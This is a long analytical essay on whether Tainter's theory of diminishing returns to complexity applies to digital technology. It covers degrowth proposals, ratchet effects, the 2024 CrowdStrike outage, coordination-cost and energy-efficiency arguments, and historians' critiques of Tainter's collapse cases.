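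In *Refactoring Society* (2016), Barath Raghavan and Daniel Pargman argue that when a society's accumulated complexity uses more resources than it brings in, the right response is to *refactor* it. Programmers refactor a program when they reorganise its code to make it simpler without changing what it does.

Pargman thinks that most proposals for sustainability add complexity. Engineers replace ordinary electricity grids with smart ones and slow trains with high-speed ones, and they fit coal power stations with carbon capture equipment. Each change addresses a real problem but leaves society with more to build and maintain, as Tainter would predict.

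A programmer can refactor safely because automated tests show whether the program still works. Nobody has such tests for a pension system or a food supply, or can switch off either system while rewriting it. Comparing social reform to refactoring also leaves out the people who make their living from the parts a reformer would remove.

Raghavan and Pargman (2017), in *Means and Ends in Human-Computer Interaction*, turned refactoring into a design rule called *disintermediation*, which means removing the layers between people and what they need while keeping most of the benefits. Their example is cattle farming, where they quote the farmer and writer Wendell Berry's joke that American experts "can take a solution and divide it neatly into two problems". Cattle once ate grass and manured the field they stood in. In a feedlot, the farmer must buy grain grown elsewhere with synthetic fertiliser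 and pay to dispose of the manure.

Raghavan and Pargman's example from office work is Hoffice, a network founded in Stockholm in 2013. Its members turn their kitchens into shared workplaces for a day, usually for four to ten people, so they don't need to heat several homes or rent an office. Members organise it through commercial social media, so it removes one intermediary but still depends on another. For cloud services, Raghavan and Pargman suggest spreading the computers among many owners while keeping one coherent service for users. They consider the engineering fairly straightforward and think it would be harder to satisfy users who expect unlimited computing everywhere at once.

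Removing an intermediary can also make a society more complex. If 100 households buy from 10 farms through one shop, there are 110 relationships to manage. If every household deals directly with every farm, there are 1,000. The shop reduces the work of managing relationships, as hierarchies do in Tainter's theory. Raghavan and Pargman propose software to match households with local farms, and they accept that it would add some intermediation. Whether the result is simpler depends on how much of a supermarket's supply chain the software replaces.

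### Three kinds of complexity

*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply Tainter's theory to digital technology. It aims to explain why "digital de-escalation", meaning slowing or reversing the digitisation of society, is so difficult.

The literature search began with the reading list from a project in which five students built a solar-powered web server out of a salvaged smartphone. The list grew to 40 items, including 16 books. The researchers then searched four databases for work that combined computing, degrowth and complexity. They cut Google Scholar's 31,700 results to 34 by keeping only review articles and adding the term "low-tech". They ended with 15 articles from all four databases.

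Girard and colleagues excluded articles that did not have computing as a central theme or that took economic growth or the present course of computing for granted. Their review is therefore a good guide to how critics of digital growth think about complexity, but it cannot show that the critics are right, because it leaves out the people who disagree with them. They also say they rely mainly on French sources.

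They found writers using "complexity" in three senses. One is *infrastructural complexity*, the complexity of devices, the industries that make them and the networks that connect them. A phone may contain up to 50 chemical elements and a chip with billions of transistors, and few products involve so many specialists who never meet. Girard and colleagues trace that chip from mines, mostly in poorer countries, through a factory in Taiwan that depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, to assembly in China.

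*Socio-political complexity* is complexity in Tainter's sense. Girard and colleagues take the measures from his book, add some from his 2006 article and look for a digital counterpart to each.

| Tainter's measure | Digital counterpart, according to Girard and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Size of the society | Activity at the South Pole, in space and in virtual worlds |
| Number of parts | A longer-lived population, and 20 billion connected devices |
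| Variety of roles, and hierarchy | New service jobs, and a wider gap between those who control technology and everyone else |
| Means of organisation | Online administration, and instant co-ordination of governments, firms, families and clubs |
| Technical capability | The devices, factories and networks described above |
| Information produced and sent | Data traffic growing by 25 per cent a year and storage in data centres by 40 per cent, on 2018 figures |

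Some of these counterparts are weak. The twenty billion devices are mostly copies of a much smaller number of models, whereas Tainter's figure for the Casablanca landings counts types of object. Better health has enlarged the population, but much of that growth came from clean water, vaccines and antibiotics before computers were common. The row on hierarchy mixes complexity with inequality, which Tainter treats separately.

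The row on organisation is the most useful. Organisation is half of Tainter's definition of complexity, but his own counts leave it out. Networks record who is co-ordinating with whom, so a digital society may be the first in which researchers could measure organisation. Girard and colleagues do not try to measure it, but they list examples, such as people who change plans at the last minute by text message.

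They argue that global trade and administration make it possible to produce digital equipment, which in turn allows trade and administration to become more elaborate.

*Ontological complexity* is the richness of people's relations with nature and with one another. Girard and colleagues take the idea partly from the French thinker Edgar Morin, who criticised science for breaking wholes into isolated parts, and it has little to do with Tainter. Some of the writers they review believe that life on screens reduces this richness. One of their examples, "nature-deficit disorder", is a popular writer's phrase and not a recognised diagnosis.

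Girard and colleagues want less complexity in supply chains and institutions and more in the way people relate to the world. These aims are compatible only because "complexity" means something different in each. A walk in the woods does not need specialists or an energy subsidy, so the theory of diminishing returns does not apply to it.

Girard and colleagues argue that digital infrastructure is becoming vulnerable because its returns are falling. They define marginal return as benefit divided by cost, which is the average return. Their main evidence is that copper ores have become less than half as rich over a century. (They give the metal content as 1.8 and then 0.8 kilograms a tonne, figures that make sense only as percentages.) Poorer ore makes copper more costly to extract, but that does not show that society gets less from the next data centre than from the last one, and they give no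 figures for the benefits.

### Three ratchets

Girard and colleagues find three ratchet effects that make complexity in digital societies hard to reverse, and this is the most original part of their article. Tainter also describes a ratchet effect, in standing armies and free bread.

The *social ratchet* holds individuals through what Girard and colleagues call attachments, meaning both affection and dependence. People love their phones, and they also need them to reach the bank, the doctor and the tax office. Girard and colleagues borrow the idea of a "radical monopoly" from the social critic Ivan Illich. A kind of product has a radical monopoly when people can no longer meet a need without it, whereas an ordinary monopoly means that one brand has driven out its rivals. When a government accepts a form only online, for example, someone who gives up the internet also loses access to that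 service.

The *technological ratchet* comes from *network effects*, which make a product more useful the more people have it. Suppose 60 of your friends use one messaging service and 40 use another, whose better features are worth as much to you as 10 extra friends. You join the larger one, which makes it slightly more attractive to the next person. An early lead can become permanent this way, even if it arose by chance.

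Girard and colleagues define this effect by quoting Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who were disputing how often it locks people into bad choices. Network effects can also work in reverse. When users began to leave the social network MySpace, those who remained had less reason to stay. Most moved to another online network, though, so the ratchet may hold for digital communication as a whole while individual companies rise and fall.

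Network effects also complicate applying Tainter's theory. Each new user makes a network more useful to the others, so returns increase, whereas Tainter's explanation of collapse requires diminishing returns. Girard and colleagues rely on both without reconciling them. Returns may rise while a network is gaining users and fall once everyone has joined, which would fit the first part of Tainter's curve. Or they may rise for users while falling for the miners who supply the copper, in which case the network could keep growing well after it had become a burden on everything else.

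The *political ratchet* is the argument that leaders will not dismantle a technology when the disadvantages are immediate and the benefits come much later, because they lose legitimacy if they withdraw comforts the public has come to expect. Girard and colleagues, who make this argument, also claim that digitisation concentrates power so heavily that ordinary people have no influence. Taken literally, the two arguments conflict, because leaders need not fear a public without influence. Both could hold if people can resist losing comforts but are unable to initiate changes.

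Researchers have since described similar effects in artificial intelligence. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that concentrated power, market pressure and weak regulation encourage path dependence, in which early choices narrow later ones, and rebound effects, in which efficiency gains lead to more use. They drew on a literature review and six interviews, and present the interviews only as illustrations. Their report makes the ratchets more plausible for AI but does not measure their strength.

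### Simplification from below

Girard and colleagues think that individuals have almost no influence over the system, so they put their hopes in local groups. They discuss the anarchist Murray Bookchin's plan to replace nation-states with federations of self-governing towns. They also accept a warning from other degrowth researchers that the movement must get beyond localism. Their preferred answer is *cosmolocalism*, in which communities around the world share designs and knowledge but make things locally.

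They also propose a procedure for giving technologies up. A group first maps what its members are attached to and what they depend on for their livelihood, then decides together what to give up and what should replace it. They argue that people need help with this because someone who gives up a device knows exactly what they will lose, while someone who adopts a new one does not yet know all its benefits.

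For people who cannot do without digital tools, they favour *low-tech*, meaning technology that is simple, durable and easy to repair. Their examples include *Low-tech Magazine*'s solar-powered website, which goes offline when bad weather lasts too long; a community wireless network in Detroit; and "sneakernets" in India, where people share files by carrying storage devices from place to place.

*Permacomputing* is a related movement, named after permaculture, a way of farming that imitates natural ecosystems. The Finnish programmer and artist Ville-Matias Heikkilä proposed it in 2020. *Permacomputing Aesthetics* (Mansoux, Howell and colleagues, 2023), which Heikkilä co-wrote, describes a community of practice that treats limits as positive and looks for creativity in scarce computing resources. Its members try to keep programs small and make existing chips last as long as possible. They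 do not need to expect a collapse to find this worthwhile, since a phone that works for ten years is useful anyway.

These projects show that people can run digital services with modest means, but they are weaker evidence that people will give up richer services. Girard and colleagues mention StreetNet, a wireless network that Cubans built for themselves because the government restricted internet access. Its builders wanted more connection than they had, and they used a simple system because they could not get a complicated one.

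### Tainter's own advice

In 2006 Tainter set out seven strategies for coping with complexity, and six of them bear directly on these proposals. (The seventh, a technological revolution that lowers costs, is a hope that the advocates of digital simplification mostly do not share.)

One of Tainter's strategies is to be aware of how complexity develops, which he considers essential to any long-term effort. Much of the work on limits and ratchets is an attempt to create that awareness. Another strategy is to leave a problem unsolved. Tainter's example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas that Congress abandoned in 1993 because of its rising cost. (His article misdates this to 2003.) Collective renunciation applies the same strategy to phones and platforms.

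An institution can also pay the cost, as governments do by raising taxes. A software company could provide all the support its products require and charge for it, but a rival that left customers to solve their own problems could then undercut it. This helps explain why the industry prefers to shift the cost. The supply chains that Girard and colleagues trace shift costs in a similar way on a larger scale, since the people who live beside the mines bear costs that are not included in the price of a phone.

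Tainter's remaining two strategies are to find subsidies, such as new sources of energy, and to connect costs with benefits. The last of these is the best support in his work for simplification from below, because small groups can see costs that the managers of a hierarchy miss. In a village that runs its own wireless network, the people who want a faster connection also know who will have to climb the mast to make repairs. But the villagers cannot make the chips, and even the students' solar-powered server depended on a phone from the global supply chain.

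Tainter suggests that awareness, new subsidies and connecting costs with benefits may help in the long run, but that leaving problems unsolved, paying the cost or shifting it may do damage over time. Degrowth advocates take the opposite view on two of these strategies, rejecting new subsidies and recommending that some problems be left unsolved. Tainter adds that every solution is temporary, because industrial societies keep generating complexity and have no best level of complexity to settle at.

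### Whether society can use less energy

Tainter, like Girard and colleagues, accepts that complexity requires energy. He expects problems to keep arising, so he concludes that a sustainable society must go on using a great deal of energy. Girard and colleagues believe the planet cannot supply more energy, and conclude that complexity has to fall.

They reach this conclusion by ruling out one of Tainter's three outcomes, continued complexity sustained by new resources. They think such resources are probably out of reach because humanity has crossed six of nine *planetary boundaries*, which are limits that earth scientists have estimated for processes such as climate change, freshwater use, species loss, and the release of nitrogen and phosphorus. A 2025 update raised the count to seven. Ruling out new resources leaves voluntary simplification as the only alternative to collapse.

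None of the nine boundaries is a limit on energy. The climate boundary is a strong reason against burning more coal, oil and gas, but a much weaker one against using solar, wind or nuclear power, which emit little carbon dioxide. A society with abundant clean power may well use it to dig more mines, clear more forest and make more fertiliser, and so push harder against the other boundaries, in a pattern that resembles Tainter's spiral. It could also use the energy to relieve pressures, for instance by desalinating seawater or recycling metals. The crossed boundaries therefore count heavily against a new energy subsidy from fossil fuels, but they count against other kinds only if people would use the energy in ways that add to those pressures overall.

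The historical precedent also fits degrowth poorly. Girard and colleagues cite Tainter's Byzantine case as evidence that a society can choose to become simpler. But Tainter calls systematic simplification "truly rare", and the Byzantines resorted to it in desperation. Their simplification came from the government, not from local groups, and the empire used its recovered strength to expand. Tainter's modern parallel is companies that cut layers of management in order to compete. In both cases people simplified in order to grow again later, which is not the aim of degrowth.

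Girard and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that simplification sacrifices durability because a society that simplifies adapts to its problems instead of overcoming them. This follows Tainter's distinction between *sustainability*, which means continuing a way of life that people value, and *resilience*, which means adjusting when conditions change and may require giving that way of life up. He thinks most people prefer to keep their way of life. Degrowth advocates reply that many would be happier with a calmer and more local life, so the sacrifice would be smaller than it looks.

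Simplification would itself take some organising. Girard and colleagues adopt a definition of degrowth as a reduction in production and consumption that a society plans democratically, with attention to social justice. Such a plan would require officials to decide which services to close, inspectors to check that firms comply, and help for people who lose their jobs. In Tainter's terms, this would increase complexity, at least during the transition.

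The disagreement is partly about why digital complexity grows. If it grows because companies look for uses for spare capacity, as in the cornucopian loop, then some of it solves no pressing problem and people could drop it without losing much. A second video-streaming service may be an example. If it grows because hospitals, banks and tax offices had problems to solve, cutting it would bring those problems back. Tainter's theory was built for complexity that solves problems. Degrowth advocates borrow his account of the burdens of complexity, but their hope of a painless reduction depends on there being plenty of complexity that solves no pressing problem, and nobody in this literature has estimated how much there is.

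### A failure and a recovery

Girard and colleagues caution that the collapsed ancient societies Tainter studied were far smaller and simpler than today's global economy, whose members depend on one another through trade and diplomacy. They add that modern economies rely on innovation, which in Tainter's theory can postpone diminishing returns. Because they studied only the digital sector, they say that reliable conclusions about vulnerability would require similar work on many others. Still, they do not rule out that a digital failure could spread through a highly digitised country and disrupt its institutions.

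A recent failure gives some idea of how that might happen. On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software and kept them from restarting normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows.

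The affected computers included those at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the damage was far greater than that percentage suggests. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Technicians often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete a single file. CrowdStrike's customers did most of this work, as Tainter's remark about the software industry would suggest, and Delta later sued CrowdStrike to recover its losses.

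CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of the affected software was running again by 29 July. No institution disappeared and nobody had to adopt a simpler way of doing things, so the outage was far from a collapse in Tainter's sense. It resembles Rome's recovery from its defeats by Hannibal more than the aftermath of Hadrianople. Companies had spare technicians and enough money to absorb the losses, and the 99 per cent of Windows computers that the outage had not affected still worked.

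The quick recovery is evidence against the idea that one software error could bring down a digital society. It is weaker evidence about whether digital societies are becoming more fragile, which depends on whether failures are growing faster than the reserves available to repair them. A single event cannot show a trend. The outage did show that many organisations can fail at the same moment because they bought the same product.

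It also left the hardware intact. Technicians could repair the computers because the machines had power and undamaged chips, and the correct software still existed elsewhere. An electromagnetic pulse of the kind Vardi imagined would destroy the chips, and a long stoppage at the factories in Taiwan would prevent anyone from replacing them quickly.

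## The case that digital technology makes complexity cheaper

Airlines, hospitals and banks suffer when their computers fail because computers do work that people once did by hand, and do it much more cheaply. On this view, the dependence that worries Tainter's followers exists because computers are worth using. If computing lowers the cost of complexity or increases its benefits, a society can become more complex and still have a larger surplus than before.

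### Cheaper coordination

Much of what Tainter counts as the cost of complexity comes from handling information. Officials keep records, pass on instructions and check that people have followed them. Tainter suggested in 1988 that the need to process information is probably one reason complex societies arose. He also thought the returns on processing information fall, partly because the more information people gather, the more of it repeats what they already know.

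Economists have a theory that coordination costs limit complexity by limiting how finely people divide up their work. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that these costs are more often the limit than the size of the market, which Adam Smith thought was the main one. A large city has enough paediatricians to divide the childhood diseases among themselves, but few specialise in a single disease, because parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

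In Becker and Murphy's model, a "team" is everyone who contributes to a product, including people at different firms. As the number of specialists, n, grows, each worker produces more because they can concentrate on fewer tasks, but the coordination cost per worker also rises. The team reaches its best size when one more specialist would add as much cost as benefit.

Suppose an organization has n specialists, the benefit per worker is 20√n, and the coordination cost per worker is c × n, where c is the cost of dealing with one colleague. Adding a specialist then brings each worker about 10/√n in benefit and c in cost. If c is 1, the added benefit and cost are equal at n = 100. If computers halve c, they are equal at n = 400.

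| Situation | Specialists | Benefit per worker | Coordination cost per worker | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| c = ½ | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| c returns to 1, team stays at 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Halving the cost of each working relationship quadruples the size of the team and doubles what each worker has left after coordination costs. Each worker's total coordination cost also doubles, so Tainter is still right that a more complex society costs more per person. Workers can bear the higher cost because the benefit to each of them doubles too.

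The bottom row of the table supports Tainter's view. If the computers fail and coordination returns to its old cost, a team that cannot shrink quickly has nothing left after covering that cost. Becker and Murphy assume that teams adjust to their best size, but Tainter's ratchet effect is a reason to doubt this.

The model also gives a reason to doubt Tainter's view that learning yields less and less. Suppose workers come to know four times as much, but this only doubles the benefit at any given team size, to 40√n. With c at 1, the best team size grows from 100 to 400 and each worker's surplus rises from 100 to 400. Surplus has grown as much as knowledge, so returns to learning don't diminish here. This happens because people who know more can specialise more. Returns would still diminish if knowledge helped less or if coordination costs rose faster with team size.

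AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, may cut these costs further. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets does much to shape firms. People have to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep to them, and agents could do all of this very cheaply.

Their most relevant example is a method of matching people with jobs, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. It produces stable matches, meaning that no worker and employer would both rather have each other than the partners they got. But participants must rank their options, which is a lot of work when there are a thousand employers. A software agent with a record of its user's preferences could do the ranking. The more complex institution would then require less effort from its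 members than the simple one they use now.

Shahidi and colleagues also describe ways this could go wrong. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they have more trouble choosing. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers of the same product charge the same price, since buyers could easily compare prices, but this largely didn't happen. Firms may also respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare, which would resemble the contest over tax loopholes that Tainter describes.

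The savings from cheap information are also limited. If handling information makes up 30 per cent of an institution's costs, making it free leaves the other 70 per cent. Roman soldiers would still have needed food, however good the tax records were. The argument from coordination is therefore strongest for banks, insurers and government offices, where records are most of the work, and weakest for armies, farms and mines.

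### Ideas that many people can use at once

Only one person can eat a given loaf of bread, but any number of people can use the same recipe. Economists call goods like the recipe *nonrival*, and Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property in 1990. A firm can double a factory's output by building a second one with the same machines and number of workers, without inventing the product again. Since doubling the machines and workers is enough to double output, doubling the ideas as well should more than double it, which means returns to scale are increasing.

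Software is close to a pure case of falling average cost because, as Shahidi and colleagues note, copying it costs almost nothing. The economist Brian Arthur gave the example of Microsoft Windows. The first disk cost Microsoft about $50 million, and each later one cost about $3. The average cost is therefore about $53 a copy at a million copies and $4 at 50 million. Network effects can also raise the benefit to each user as the number of users grows.

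Tainter's point about the software industry weakens this example. If each user spends ten hours learning the program and dealing with its faults, and values that time at $20 an hour, the true cost is $253 a copy at a million copies and $204 at 50 million. The cost still falls, but by about a fifth instead of more than nine-tenths, because each new user has to spend those ten hours. Increasing returns are much larger for software that runs unattended, such as the code that routes telephone calls.

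Romer's argument and Tainter's can also both be true, because Romer's is about using an idea more widely and Tainter's is about finding the next one. If the next idea costs twice as much to find and helps each user half as much, each dollar spent finding it brings a quarter of the benefit per user. It is still as good an investment if four times as many people use it. Growing markets could therefore hide diminishing returns in research for a long time, but only until everyone who could use the ideas already does.

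### How much room physics leaves

A computer uses energy for every operation, so the energy that complexity requires also depends on how much further the energy per operation can fall. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy of a useful operation at about 100 joules in the 1940s and around a trillionth of a joule in modern accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI.

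The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that there is a minimum. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it can be only one of them. The memory has become more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must become at least as much more disorderly, which means they must absorb heat. The least possible heat is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the calculation is:

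1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

One joule could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Sharma (2026) reports in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that Nvidia's Rubin AI chip can do about 50 million billion 4-bit operations a second and draws between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. That works out to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or roughly 14 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

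That comparison overstates the gap, because even a 4-bit multiplication takes many steps. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a chip must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each multiplication. Counting each switch as one erased bit makes the gap much smaller.

They also estimate a practical limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the type of chip in nearly all computers. Transistors need perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to hold a bit reliably, and charging the wires between them takes energy too.

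| 4-bit operation | Joules | Rubin uses about |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin at peak speed | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – |
| Practical ceiling for CMOS chips | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 times as much |
| Landauer minimum, 3,000 switches | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5,000 times as much |
| Landauer minimum, 30 switches | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 500,000 times as much |

The 200-fold figure is uncertain, since Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than those of 2023. They find that the efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about twenty years.

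*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic, describing progress as already flattening near a floor of about 10⁻¹³ joules. But Rubin's peak figure is below that floor, so the floor must either apply to more precise operations or be too high.

Computers have more room to improve than the table suggests because they rarely run at peak efficiency. Nvidia's figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, and a real system also spends energy on memory, networks and cooling. Sharma puts actual AI work at about 10⁻¹² joules per operation, and *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 10 to 100 times as much for whole systems. The human brain suggests that computers could use far less energy. Sharma's central estimate is that the brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second on 20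 watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each, though this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

The Landauer limit also does not fix how much useful work a joule can do, because a better program may need fewer operations. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, estimates that hardware and software improvements together could still raise the number of AI problems solved per joule about a millionfold. This estimate is the unachieved part of a trillionfold gain that the computer scientist Bill Joy forecast in 1999, so it is weaker evidence than a calculation from physics.

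These figures cover only the energy used per operation. They exclude the energy used to make the chips, and total energy use can still rise if people respond to more efficient computing by doing more of it.

### Tainter's seventh strategy

Tainter accepts that complexity can sometimes recover its costs. The last of the seven strategies in his 2006 article is to "recalibrate or revolutionize the activity", by which he means adopting new kinds of complexity that lower costs and whose parts reinforce one another, so that returns increase. His main example is the steam engine, which made coal cheaper and so made more engines worth building. Engineers then put the engines on rails, which made coal and other goods cheaper to deliver. He lists the Information Revolution alongside the Agricultural and Industrial ones, and adds as a "hopeful note" that such revolutions often seem to come just when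 people need them.

His more recent example is the American armed forces since the 1970s. Their weapons now depend on sensors, satellites, software and command systems, and he calls these forces vastly more complex than any earlier military. Yet he thinks this complexity saves money, because accurate weapons reduce the need for ammunition, aircraft, other weapons platforms and people.

A guided bomb can cost more than an unguided one but destroy each target for less money. In a hypothetical example, an unguided bomb costs $2,000 and one in fifty hits its target, so each target destroyed costs $100,000. A guided bomb costs $25,000 and four in five hit, so each target costs about $31,000. But the guided bomb needs satellites, and if these cost $1 billion, the savings cover them only after about 14,500 targets.

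Tainter gives no figures for the savings, and a saving on each target does not mean a smaller military budget. His account of arms races also implies that rivals will copy the technology, which would erode the advantage but not necessarily the saving. Still, because the example is his own, it shows that he does not think rising costs are an inevitable result of complexity.

### Rare, temporary and in need of energy

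Tainter responds to such hopes that true revolutions are rare and that all solutions to the problem of complexity are temporary. He also thinks that innovation takes resources. He told Utah State University that innovation depends on the cost of energy and on good returns to investment, and that without some unforeseen development it will become "either unproductive or unaffordable".

The rarity of revolutions helps us estimate how often to expect a new one. It is weak evidence against the view that we are living through one now, especially since Tainter includes the Information Revolution in his own list of them.

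A much better reply to the arguments from coordination and physics is that solutions are temporary. In the worked example, coordination costs fall once, and the team grows until another specialist again brings no gain. The surplus is bigger, but new problems can use it up too. For the gains to continue, coordination costs have to keep falling, and the efficiency of present chips has a limit. But a temporary solution can last a long time. Tainter thinks the right energy subsidy can support complex problem solving for centuries, and he gives no reason why a more efficient way of handling information should not last as long.

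Tainter's reply is weakest against the argument from reuse. Discovering an idea takes energy and people, but only once, however many people use it. Unlike an oil field, which gets emptier every year, Quicksort, a method of sorting lists that the computer scientist Tony Hoare devised around 1960, works as well as it ever did. A society could stop making discoveries and keep the benefit of the old ones, as long as it could still run its computers. Tainter's point about the energy and people that innovation requires applies only if the society also needs new ideas and AI does not make them much easier to find.

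How often a society needs new solutions depends on the kind of problem. Spammers learn to get round a filter, and the company that wrote it then has to pay for a better one. War, crime and tax avoidance are similar, because opponents change what they do in response to each solution. Tainter's reply is strong here even against the argument that solutions can be reused, since the old solution still works on the problem it was designed for, but that problem no longer exists. Problems such as sorting a list or predicting the tides stay the same, so their solutions can be reused.

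## Whether past collapses support the theory

Tainter bases his claim that every solution is temporary on past societies, most of them agrarian. The claim depends on his account of how those societies ended, which many historians and archaeologists dispute.

### Whether the theory could fail a test

The British anthropologist Edmund Leach reviewed Tainter's book in the London Review of Books in 1988, under the title *Sudden Losses of Complexity*, and thought its argument was circular. Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity, so any society that collapses loses complexity by definition. He also offers no single outside cause, such as drought or invasion. Leach concluded that "complexity" was only a name for whatever combination of factors had brought a particular society down.

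Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity, but his explanation of why it happens could still be false. He claims that before societies collapsed, they were getting less and less from each addition to their complexity. A state that collapsed while its people were still getting better roads, harvests and defences for each increase in tax would be evidence against this. Tainter replied to Leach in a letter to the London Review of Books, saying that the review contained many misunderstandings.

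The theory's exceptions make it hard to test. A society with declining returns on complexity may collapse, but it may also find an energy subsidy as Europe did, simplify as Byzantium did, be conquered by a neighbour, or last for centuries because no great shock comes. Although each exception is reasonable, together they cover almost everything that can happen to a state. The theory does rule out the collapse of a society with healthy returns, but nobody can look for such a case without measuring returns.

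Leach also complained that Tainter's sample was far from random. Tainter barely mentions the Aztecs and Incas and leaves out most of the later history of China, Korea and Japan. A worse problem is that all eighteen of his opening sketches are of societies that collapsed. Declining returns in all eighteen would be strong evidence for the theory if few surviving states of the same age had them, but almost no evidence if nearly all did. Middleton (2012), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a long review of research on collapse, points out that scholars can find the supposed signs of decline in societies that did not collapse.

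Some of Leach's objections concern the cases themselves. He had lived among the Kachin of highland Burma, some of whose communities have chiefs while others are egalitarian. Tainter credited him with showing that political expansion with too little return to local people leads to disaffection and collapse. Leach denied having argued this. He did not regard the egalitarian communities as a collapsed form of the others, and most of them were larger. Tainter's definition of complexity includes both size and hierarchy, so most of the egalitarian communities were more complex by the first measure and less complex by the second. The Kachin are a minor example, but the same difficulty arises wherever a society grows in one respect and shrinks in another.

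### What it was that collapsed

The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a book of essays responding to Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005). They argue that a people rarely disappears along with its social order. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, and the rulers who took over from Rome in western Europe adopted much of Roman culture.

This does little to weaken Tainter's theory, because he defines collapse in terms of political organisation, not extinction. Middleton criticises McAnany and Yoffee for appearing to suggest that collapse almost never happens. He thinks that political entities collapse fairly often, while the civilisations around them usually continue. Sharratt (2023) adds that archaeologists who stress continuity too much overlook how varied and inventive life after a collapse could be.

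Continuity is more of a problem for particular cases. The archaeologist George Cowgill proposed that scholars should not call the breakup of an empire into smaller independent states a collapse, since each state may be as complex as before. The end of the Western Chou kingdom in 771 BC, which Tainter counts as a collapse, may be an example. The historian Edward Shaughnessy thinks that year would have seemed much like those before and after it. Li Feng, another historian, agrees with Tainter that the dynasty had long been weakening, but blames its fall on a military strategy of the last king and thinks the dynasty could otherwise have lasted longer.

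Tainter could reply that the territory under one government shrank and central control declined, which are two of his signs of collapse. But the regional lords also had courts and officials, and their number may have grown. Whether complexity fell depends on the relative weight given to the centre and the regions, which Tainter's definition does not specify.

Past collapses often mainly affected rulers and elites, according to the University of Tokyo's summary of Middleton's research. Some archaeologists think Greece became more equal after the Mycenaean palaces fell. In the Río Verde valley of Oaxaca, Mexico, commoners rejected some of the elite's customs and put sacred places to new uses. This evidence fits Tainter's idea that a collapse can relieve people of burdens that were no longer worth bearing, but it fits equally well with the idea that the elite was the problem.

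### Returns that nobody measured

In 2004 Tainter reviewed *Historical Dynamics* by Peter Turchin, a population biologist who had turned to history. Tainter objected that Turchin's numbers rested on rankings, personal judgement and arbitrary cut-offs. In *A response to the review by Joseph A. Tainter of Historical Dynamics*, Turchin (2004) answered that a crude test was better than none. He also wrote that Tainter's own definition gives no way to measure the complexity of a particular society.

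Turchin also argued that the theory does not predict collapse. He thought that, if written as equations, it would be a *first-order model*, in which a variable's rate of change depends only on its current value. Such a system rises towards an equilibrium and stays there. To rise and then fall, it needs a second variable that responds with a delay, as fox numbers do to rabbit numbers.

The earlier worked example has the same difficulty, since a society could stop at a complexity of eight and keep its surplus permanently. Turchin is right about the curve on its own. But Tainter's full argument also includes the reserves a government uses up and the old commitments it cannot get rid of. He never put these into equations, so he never showed how large they must be to produce a collapse.

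Turchin also asked how the Hopewell culture of North America, the town of Cahokia with 40,000 people, and a Roman Empire of perhaps 60 million could all have collapsed because they were too complex. This objection is weaker, because Tainter's theory sets no fixed level at which a society becomes too complex. A small society with little energy to spare can reach poor returns on added complexity long before a rich one does. Turchin had better grounds for asking what a five-hundred-year decline in Rome explains. He counted three Roman collapses, in the first century BC, the third century AD and the sixth, while Tainter described one long decline.

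No one has calculated the marginal return on complexity for any ancient state. The closest evidence is probably the harvest record of southern Mesopotamia, which Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, takes from the archaeologists Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams. Under the Third Dynasty of Ur, from about 2100 to 2000 BC, the state expanded irrigation, encouraged settlement and collected taxes through a large bureaucracy.

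| Period | Harvest per hectare (litres) | Seed per hectare (litres) | Harvest per litre of seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2900–2300 BC | 2,030 | about 28 | about 74 |
| Third Dynasty of Ur | 1,134 | 55 | about 21 |
| By 1700 BC | 718 | – | – |

Farmers were sowing twice as much seed and harvesting little more than half as much grain. Each hectare still needed the same amount of labour, so by 1700 BC they got about a third as much grain for their work as farmers had before 2300 BC. Over the following thousand years or so, the number of settlements fell by 40 per cent.

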